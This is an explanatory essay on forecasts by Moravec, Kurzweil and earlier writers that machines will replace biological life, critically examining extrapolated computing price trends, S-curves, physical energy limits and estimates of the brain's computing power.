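# Forecasts that growth in computing will lead to machines replacing biological life

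## What the forecast claims and where it came from

The succession forecast is the claim that self-maintaining, self-reproducing machines will replace biological life, usually by a stated date. Its best-known advocates are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. Both observe that a fixed sum of money buys more computing every year. They conclude that machines will out-think people, design their own successors and spread into space, while biological humans become marginal or turn into something else. Both men regard this outcome as broadly good.

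Six premises carry the argument:

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper, at a pace steady enough to project decades ahead.
2. A human brain does a known amount of computing, so one can work out when that amount becomes affordable.
3. Ability follows hardware: once machines have enough computing, software that matches human performance arrives soon after.
4. Machines can reproduce, in the sense that they can build more machines without human help.
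5. Machines improve faster than biology does.
6. Machines therefore displace biological life, which loses the resources or territory that it needs.

The date for human-level machines is based on the trend in computing prices, an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the assumption that the necessary software will follow from the hardware. The prediction that machines will succeed biological life also depends on claims that they will reproduce, improve themselves and displace it. Those three claims could be true or false regardless of the date.

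The price premise is that the amount of computing a fixed sum buys grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity of 100 that grows by 10 per cent a year reaches 110, then 121, then about 133, so each year's gain is bigger than the last although the rate stays the same. If a fixed sum buys ten times as much computing every five years, the doubling time, which is how long the amount takes to double, is about eighteen months.

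A replicator is anything whose copies inherit its features. Suppose that one kind of machine copies itself every month and a slower kind every two months, and that the year starts with one of each. By the end of December there are 4,096 fast copiers and 64 slow ones. The fast kind now makes up 98 per cent of the total, even though the slow kind has grown 64-fold. The fast kind's growth harms the slow kind only when both run short of the same metal or power.

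### Ability, independence and replacement

People who discuss the forecast often fail to distinguish between the conclusions that machines will be as able as people, that they will no longer need people, and that they will replace life. These outcomes need not occur together. A machine that outperforms every living engineer still depends on people if people mine its copper and run its power station. Grass survives without human help, though it has little or no intelligence.

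According to an attendee's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described two routes to the destruction of the planet at a symposium that year. In the "High IQ" route, intelligent machines take over. In the "Low IQ" route, molecule-sized machines copy themselves out of control and turn everything into "gray goo", which would replace life without being intelligent. Independent machines could also leave life in place if they moved somewhere that suited them better than Earth, with its moisture and oxygen.

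Moravec's writing shifts between these meanings. In *Mind Children* (1988), he says the change will be complete when machines handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", which describes independence. He also predicts in the book that humanity will be "swept away by the tide of cultural change", which is replacement. The step from independence to replacement requires the sixth premise.

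### From Butler to Kurzweil

The idea is much older than the computer. Samuel Butler, a young Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, raised it in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He suggested that people play the role for machines that natural selection plays for animals and plants, by keeping and improving the designs that serve them. He expected that man would in time become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

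Butler did not think this meant extinction, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, produce their young, at least until the machines developed reproductive organs "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive". He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. Scholars still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or to mock him, so it is unclear how seriously to take the letter.

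Samuel Butler also kept changing his mind. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of self-reproducing machines in nineteenth-century thought, describes an 1865 essay in which he treated machines as extra limbs of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he argued that machines already reproduce collectively, since other machines make nearly all of them. The history also discusses George Eliot, who in 1879 imagined machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" that drive people to extinction and leave a planet full of intricate activity but no conscious beings to enjoy it.

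In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal took Butler's idea about extra limbs to an extreme in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. His scenario begins with a physiologist whose body fails and who chooses to live on as a brain in a cylinder, supplied with blood by an artificial heart and lungs and wired to whatever senses and limbs the work requires. Such brains then link up into compound minds. Synthetic parts replace brain cells one at a time, without any break in consciousness, until the inheritance of the original life on Earth dwindles to "some curious relic". Bernal thought that space would hasten the process, because a being with no organic material could do without warmth and air. In this forecast, people themselves become the machines that replace biological life. Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening.

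Moravec supplied what Butler and Bernal had lacked, a rate of progress from which to calculate a date. He was then at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle steer itself around obstacles using a television camera, and his program needed several minutes of computing for every frame. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) argued that artificial intelligence was progressing slowly because computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it does best.

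The essay begins with the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses and squid, in birds and in mammals, which Moravec took as a sign that intelligence cannot be very hard to build. He compared the problem to flight, where inventors struggled until they had a light, powerful engine and then refined their wings. He wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." He then estimated, in two ways, that a brain has roughly the computing power of a million PDP-10s, the standard research computer of the day, and gave a curve showing the price of computing falling tenfold every five years.

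Moravec expected prices to fall faster than that curve at first. They would drop a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors went into stoves and cars, and then the usual tenfold in the five after that. About $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. After a thousandfold fall in price, the same money would buy a million, enough hardware for a human-equivalent machine in about ten years. Fifteen years later, that hardware would cost as little as a pocket calculator. A further section describes a switching network that would let a million small processors work as one computer.

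Moravec then argued that even machines no smarter than people would cost less to make and maintain, and could work in places where keeping a human alive is very expensive. They could also take jobs as engineers and programmers and redesign themselves. In space they would turn lunar material into automatic factories, and their society would double in size much faster than any human colony. Communities with more machines per person would outgrow the rest, with the human members acting increasingly as "a parasitic drag", until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. As consolation, Moravec suggested that the machines could carry the information in human minds and genes, and that a person who wanted to keep up could have a surgeon replace the brain with a computer simulation, one small clump of neurons at a time.

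Nearly the whole succession forecast is here, but some parts have more support than others. Calculations and a graph support the hardware premises. Software development is simply supposed to "keep pace", with the remark that big computers are a great help in programming as support. There is little on self-reproduction beyond the phrase about automatic factories. The ratio that approaches zero measures shares, so the forecast would come true even if the number of people never fell, provided the machines multiplied like the fast copiers in the example above.

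Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, which argues that any intelligence elsewhere in the universe may no longer be biological, names a 1966 work by MacGowan and Ordway as an earlier treatment of Moravec's subject. But Moravec's *Mind Children* brought the forecast to a wide readership. It predicted that robots would reach human equivalence within forty years. *Robot* (1998) added a development path, which Moravec also presented in a talk in 2000. In the transcript, organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he describes four generations of general-purpose robots, developed over thirty or forty years. The first is on the level of a lizard, the second learns as a mouse does, the third rehearses its actions in an internal simulation of the world, and the fourth can reason abstractly.

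Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he expected engineers to scan the brain and copy how it works, whereas Moravec expected robots to evolve in stages. Kurzweil's later books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keep the exponential curves but mostly emphasize people merging with their machines. His view is therefore closer to Bernal's than to Butler's in 1863, and "replacement" describes it less well than it does Moravec's.

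### Genetic takeover

Moravec called the whole process a "genetic takeover". He borrowed the term from Graham Cairns-Smith, a University of Glasgow chemist whose 1982 book proposed that the first organisms on Earth were made of clay. Clay crystals grow in layers, and each new layer copies the surface beneath it, including its defects. Frozen Evolution's *Clay hypothesis of the origin of life* explains that this copying of defects amounts to a simple form of heredity. Crystals with useful patterns would spread, and some might have begun to make organic molecules that benefited them.

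The takeover starts with those molecules. The Origin of Life's *Genetic Takeover* describes the general process. An organism with one genetic material makes a second substance through its normal metabolism, its offspring inherit that substance, and the substance begins to carry heritable information. In Cairns-Smith's account, the organic material eventually took over the clay's entire genetic role and the clay disappeared, leaving the carbon-based life of today.

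Moravec (1989), in *Human Culture*, a book chapter subtitled "A Genetic Takeover Underway", applied the scheme to people. In this version, DNA has the role of the clay, and its replacement is culture, meaning the information that people keep outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture developed because it was useful to the animals that carried it, and it still needs them. Moravec predicted that once machines can maintain and copy themselves, culture will pass from machine to machine, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

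The analogy shows how something can arise in the service of its makers and later do without them, with no rebellion and nobody intending the result. It is a weak precedent, though, because the first takeover may never have happened. Cairns-Smith admitted to The Christian Science Monitor in 1985 that he had no hard evidence, and Darling, in *Cairns-Smith, Alexander Graham*, reports that the theory has not won wide acceptance. Frozen Evolution's *Organisms may have originally been based on an entirely different principle* notes that it is hard to picture how information held in crystal defects could have moved into sequences of nucleotides, the units of DNA. Even if Cairns-Smith was right, clay lost only its role in heredity and is still abundant, so a takeover in his sense would not by itself mean that biological life disappears.

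### The Stanford symposium of 2000

Moravec's *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* appeared close together and bothered Hofstadter enough that he called a public meeting at Stanford on 1 April 2000, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The official announcement, which Engelbart (2000) passed on in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, says the two books "are not the works of crackpots" but calls their scenarios surrealistic and often shocking. An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), describes an overflow crowd of 700 to 800.

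Kurzweil and Moravec argued for the forecast. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, expected intelligent machines eventually but not by 2100, because software had not kept up with hardware. John Koza, who developed the related technique of genetic programming, thought that evolving anything like a human mind would take far more computing than was available. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed the technical forecast and so wanted some of the research stopped. Moravec and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle opposed him. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine answered no to the title question because, as he writes in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, replacement is very rare in nature. The astronomer Frank Drake talked mostly about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

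So the speakers disagreed about timing, about danger and, in Kelly's case, about displacement, but none denied that intelligent machines were possible eventually. Their agreement is not evidence for the forecast, because Hofstadter chose the panel to exclude serious naysayers. *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, csy's report for the technology site Slashdot, records his admission that he did this deliberately. He wanted to discuss what such machines would mean, and a debate about whether they could exist would have taken up the afternoon. He did not make this choice out of enthusiasm for the machines. In 2008 he said that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life", according to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*.

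The physicist Roger Penrose had already made the missing case in a 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He complained that Moravec took for granted that thinking is computation and never told his readers that anyone disputes it. Penrose described two objections. The philosopher John Searle holds that a computer could in principle reproduce everything a brain does and still have no awareness or understanding. If he is right, machines could still take over, but they would feel nothing, like those on George Eliot's planet. Penrose himself held that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If so, the forecast's third premise would be false, however cheap computing became.

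## Extrapolating the price of computing

Penrose's objection would hold whatever computing cost, but the forecast's dates depend on its premise about that cost. The premise is supported by extrapolation, which means continuing a past trend into the future on the assumption that its rate or form persists. A forecaster chooses a measure, such as the price of a transistor (the electronic switch used to build computers), plots its logarithm against the date, fits a straight line to the points and extends the line.

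A logarithmic scale shows equal ratios as equal distances. The base-ten logarithms of $100, $10 and $1 are 2, 1 and 0, so a price that falls tenfold every five years drops one unit every five years and forms a straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same prices would fall steeply and then look flat near the bottom of the chart, making the rate of decline hard to read.

### Moravec's transistor prices

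The price curve in Moravec's 1978 essay falls from $100 for a transistor in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent for each transistor in a 1976 calculator. The table lists the prices he labelled. The last column gives the time a tenfold fall would take at the rate of change since the previous row.

| Year | Item | Price | Years per tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Single transistor | $100 | |
| 1957 | Single transistor | $10 | 6.0 |
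| 1960 | Single transistor | $1 | 3.0 |
| 1965 | Transistor in an integrated circuit | $0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1972 | One bit of memory | $0.01 | 7.8 |
| 1975 | One bit of memory | $0.001 | 3.0 |
| 1976 | Transistor in a four-function calculator | $0.0005 | 3.3 |

Over the full 25 years the price fell 200,000-fold, or tenfold every 4.7 years, which is close to the five years Moravec used. He called this "a remarkably stable evolution". That is fair for the whole period, but between neighbouring rows the time for a tenfold fall varies from three years to nearly eight. The item changes too, from a separate component to a bit of memory to a share of a calculator's price. Moravec also counted gains in speed and reliability as part of the fall, without showing how much they contributed.

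Extending his trend line from 1978 puts the thousandfold price fall he needed in 1993. He forecast 1988 instead because he expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the first five years. Prices had plunged when mass markets opened for transistor radios and then for pocket calculators, and he expected cheap processors to have a larger market than either. But the fastest declines in the table, tenfold in three years, would produce only a 46-fold fall in five, so his ten-year forecast required a faster decline than any the labelled prices show.

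### How the measure and the start date change the slope

Twenty years later, in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) instead plotted the computing power per unit of cost of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. This doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, whereas the transistor prices for nearly the same decades imply a doubling every 17 months. The difference compounds, so that over thirty years a tenfold gain every five years comes to a millionfold, while a doubling every two years comes to about 33,000-fold.

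An extrapolation depends on its start date because the growth rate of computing per dollar has changed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers. He found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. A line fitted from 1910 is therefore much shallower than one fitted from 1966. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of growth was itself growing exponentially. Moravec's 1998 chart also shows the doubling time shrinking to a year.

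In 1998 Moravec saw the 1990s as a period of acceleration, but in 2009 he wrote that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990. He allowed another 20 or 30 years for computers to catch up with the brain. It is hard to tell which of his two views is right while the trend is still under way. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, quotes the 2009 remark and adds that she knew of no evidence for a slowdown. She estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold roughly every four years.

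Recent figures mostly concern graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and now carry out most AI work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs in one of its datasets, but every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, show that the rate of progress depends heavily on what is measured. They studied 102 data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025 by NVIDIA, the dominant maker. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which are imprecise but good enough for much AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. Peak speed on the 64-bit numbers often needed in scientific computing doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip. Memory size and the rate at which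 chips can fetch data doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

Part of the 16-bit gain comes from circuits that earlier chips lacked. NVIDIA's data-centre chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed for earlier models. From 2017 NVIDIA also added special circuits for multiplying the tables of numbers used in AI. Huang's law, a popular industry trend, mixes precisions still further, from 16 bits down to 4, and gives nearly twice the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues find. Designers cannot keep halving the number of bits, so this source of growth will run out.

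These chips have also become more expensive. Among the best chips of each year, the launch price rose by 22.7 per cent a year and 16-bit speed by 68.7 per cent. Speed per dollar therefore rose by about 37 per cent a year, doubling in a little over two years. Memory per dollar grew by just 5.8 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about twelve years. For programs that spend most of their time moving data, progress has been far slower than the growth in speed per dollar.

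A broader measure can also give a faster growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How far off such forecasts tend to be

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, described a regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers who study technological forecasting use "Moore's law" more generally, for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. The formula is cost = c₀e^(−at), where c₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years and a is the rate of decline. The main alternative is Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It relates cost to production experience by the formula cost = bx^(−w), where x is the total number of units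 ever made, b is a constant and w measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of x lowers the cost by the same percentage.

Under Moore's law, cost falls over time regardless of how much is produced, while under Wright's law it stops falling when production stops. But if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, the two laws make identical predictions, with w = a/g. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every year and cost halves every two years. Cost then falls 29 per cent a year and 29 per cent per doubling of production, so data from that period could not be used to tell which law held.

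Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws, along with four other formulas, on 62 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data available up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They were close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

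Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A shock is permanent, in that a year of bad luck raises the starting point for every later year. Forecast errors therefore accumulate, and their variance is roughly

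K²(τ + τ²/m).

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimates the drift. The τ term represents future shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term represents the error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

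Their transistor figures can be used to work through a 30-year forecast. The series has 38 yearly prices, so m = 37. K is 0.24, and the drift is −0.50 in natural logarithms, which means the price falls by about 39 per cent in a typical year.

- **Central forecast:** the logarithm falls by 0.50 × 30 = 15, so the price drops about 3.3 million-fold.
- **Variance:** 0.24² × (30 + 900/37) = 0.0576 × 54.3 = 3.13.
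- **Standard deviation:** the square root of 3.13, or 1.77.
- **95 per cent range:** two standard deviations are 3.54, which corresponds to a factor of 34 in either direction, so the fall lies between about 95,000-fold and 110 million-fold.

This enormous range of prices corresponds to a modest range of dates. At a drift of 0.50 a year, an error of 3.54 shifts the date by about seven years, so a price forecast for thirty years ahead would probably be reached between 23 and 37 years ahead. Good years also tend to follow good years, which makes the errors larger. If this effect has the strength that best matched past errors in Farmer and Lafond's tests, the range widens to a factor of about 125, or nearly ten years either way.

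This is better than one might expect, and it is probably the best statistical support for the first premise. But Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, and at the longer horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of a trend cannot leave out the technologies that will soon fail to improve. Above all, the formula assumes that the underlying drift stays the same, so it does not cover a technology that reaches a limit.

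### S-curves and successor technologies

The physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis thinks that a ceiling always arrives. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply in this way: slowly while they are few, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again as the grass runs out. The formula is

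X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where X is the size at time t, M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the halfway point and α (alpha) sets the steepness. Long before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The formula then reduces to Me^(α(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth.

For this reason an early S-curve and an exponential look alike. When growth has covered a fraction p of the distance to the ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by p/(1 − p). The gap is 11 per cent when p is a tenth and 100 per cent at the halfway point. Modis suggests that most people would notice a gap of 15 per cent, which appears at 13 per cent of the ceiling, when fewer than three doublings remain. The gap would be noticed later in data as noisy as transistor prices. Their ordinary yearly shock is about 24 per cent, and the gap reaches that size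 at about a fifth of the ceiling.

A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that there is no ceiling nearby. But the same arithmetic also makes the ceiling hard to estimate from early data, as Modis's own examples show. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off at no more than about ten billion, while one he fits to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion.

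Modis's forecasts for computing had similar problems. He accepted that chips had about three generations of progress left, which would multiply the number of transistors by less than eight. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, which implies a ceiling below 25 billion. NVIDIA's H100, released ten years later, has 80 billion, although it is a GPU and Modis was plotting Intel's microprocessors. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population for about a decade. By the early 2020s it was around two-thirds.

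Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that another takes over when one is exhausted. He counts shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit as the fifth way of making computers, after mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In 2001 he predicted that this fifth method would reach its limit by 2019 and that exponential growth would continue without it. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves can itself form a large one. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and the waves together form a single S-curve with its own ceiling. Four successful replacements make a fifth more plausible, but a history of the computers we now have could include only successful replacements, so it gives little evidence of how often no replacement appears.

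Growth in computing outlasted 2019, as Kurzweil predicted in his reply, helped by specialised circuits, stacked memory and the joining of two chips into one device. All of these still use transistors on integrated circuits, so it is debatable whether a sixth method has arrived. But the acceleration he described did not continue. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's P100, launched in 2016, with its GB300 of 2025. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. If performance per dollar had doubled every year, as Kurzweil said in 2001 that it was doing, a dollar would buy about 512 times as much.

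### How much room physics leaves

Neither side of this argument can say where growth in computing will stop, but physics sets a minimum for the energy it uses. Most logic circuits discard information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693.

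Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, around room temperature. A 20-watt machine uses 20 joules a second, so it could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100's efficiency at up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second per watt. At that rate, 20 watts of hardware performs 2.8 × 10¹³ operations a second, and Landauer's limit would allow 250 million bit erasures for each operation. Moravec made a similar calculation in 1978 and concluded that even the brain was only about a hundred-millionth as efficient as physics permits.

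Practical chips need more than the minimum energy. A switch operating at the minimum would make constant errors, one arithmetic operation takes many switches, and the wires between them need energy too. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated these energy requirements for CMOS, the standard type of chip. They assumed 30 to 3,000 transistor switches for each 4-bit operation and arrived at a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ such operations per joule. At that ceiling, a 20-watt machine could perform roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second.

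This ceiling is about 200 times higher than the efficiency of chips in 2023, which leaves room for seven or eight more doublings. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, as Epoch AI finds it has done for leading AI chips, it will reach the ceiling in the late 2030s. If it doubles every 2.7 years, the pace Ho and colleagues cite for the period since 2000, it will do so in the 2040s. Both dates could easily be off by a decade, because the estimate for transistor switching alone spans a factor of more than 3,000. The limit affects price as well as energy, since even a free chip would need electricity that someone has to pay for.

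There may be ways past this limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing, in which the inputs of every operation can be worked out from its outputs. Such a machine erases no information, so Landauer's minimum does not apply, provided that its circuits also recover the energy they use to switch. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign. Cooling the computer is another option, because the minimum falls in proportion to temperature. At 4 kelvin it is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but on Earth refrigeration uses up the energy saved. Moravec expected machines in space not to need refrigeration. Physics therefore leaves a great deal of room for improvement, but a forecast that extends the curve far beyond the 2040s assumes a kind of computer that nobody yet sells.

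### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The amount of computing in the world can grow because chips improve or because people buy more of them. Only the first lowers the price of computing, but charts of AI's growth often combine the two. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales can be used to separate them.

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the computing performance that an average dollar bought rose about 2.5-fold after inflation. The fitted trend is 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66 per cent), a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas NVIDIA's prices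 include a large profit margin. Competition could cause a one-time drop in prices by reducing that margin, without any technical progress.

Over the same period, spending on these chips rose from about $3.8 billion a quarter to $60 billion, a 16-fold increase. Together, the two changes multiplied the computing sold each quarter by about 40. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of that growth and cheaper chips for a quarter.

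According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Electricity use has also grown faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 per cent a year, yet the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months.

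At the end of 2025 buyers were spending $240 billion a year on AI chips, and that figure had grown by about 75 per cent a year over the preceding seven quarters. If it kept growing at that rate while world output stayed at roughly $115 trillion a year, chips would absorb all of that output in about eleven years, so the growth must slow well before then. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, the supply of new computing will grow only a little faster than chips improve, doubling in somewhat over a year and a half if the recent trend in price holds.

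The trend in price might not hold, because under Wright's law the price depends on how many chips have ever been made. If that number takes four years to double instead of one, each fall in cost that used to take a year will take four. Under Moore's law, cost depends on time, so slower production would make no difference. Production has grown exponentially for almost as long as records have been kept, so past data cannot show which law will hold when that growth stops.

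## How much computing a brain is worth

To get a date for human-level hardware from the price curve, a forecaster must first estimate how much computing a brain is worth. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. The older forecasts use millions of instructions per second (MIPS) instead, but the two units are close enough for estimates this rough. By Grace's conversion, 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

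### Moravec's first estimates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's work on robot vision had convinced him that computers were too slow, so he tried to measure how much more computing power was needed.

Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power, in his 1978 essay, started from vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, so he supposed that it performs a thousand operations on each image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 computer running carefully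 hand-written code took 160 seconds to perform one, so by this estimate the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec then cut the gap roughly tenfold, because a general-purpose computer can skip parts of a picture that do not need a particular operation. In interpreted Lisp, a language that is easier to write but slower to run, the same work would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s.

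Moravec's second method used information theory. He defined computing power as (log₂ N)/t, in bits per second, where N is the number of equally likely states a system can move to in a time t. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and free to change every millisecond. That allows 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, which gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 trillion bits per second. For the PDP-10, he counted the instructions and memory locations available to the machine in each microsecond, and arrived at about 8.5 million bits per second. Moravec calls the ratio between the brain and the PDP-10 "about a million", but his figures give 4.7 million.

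This comparison favours the brain because it counts every switching element in the brain but only the instructions in the computer. Moravec points out that a processor with 100,000 components, each switching in 100 nanoseconds, could in principle reach 10¹² bits per second if someone rewired it for each task. On that basis, a brain is equivalent to 40 such processors instead of millions. The formula also counts unpredictability whether or not it is useful, so 40 billion coins tossed every millisecond would score as high as a brain.

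### The retina estimate

Twenty years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function was better understood than that of most of the brain, and robot vision programs did similar work. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each of the optic nerve's million fibres reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, which makes a million detections per image.
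2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That puts its volume below 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. The factor of 100,000 he uses to scale from retina to brain fits a retina with an area of about a third of a square centimetre. His resulting estimate of the brain's computing power is about a hundred times his 1978 estimate, taking a PDP-10 to run at roughly 1 MIPS.

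Moravec offered two checks on his estimate that a brain is worth 100 million MIPS. The first was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It evaluated chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have seemed just as plausible. The second check compared memory with speed. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, a brain stores 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. Ordinary computers have about the same ratio, but only because their buyers find it convenient.

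The estimate allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec concedes in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of *Robot* (1998), that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He has in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

### Sandberg's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a standard study of how to emulate a brain on a computer, objected that the retina is a poor sample for estimating the whole brain's computing. The retina is highly optimised, repetitive and flat, he argued, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. The commentary also contains the economist Robin Hanson's questions about whether better hardware leads to greater ability.

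Sandberg then tried two other ways of scaling up, the first of which was to count neurons. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's 10⁸, which gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small, but by his own arithmetic it is 10 to 100 times too large.

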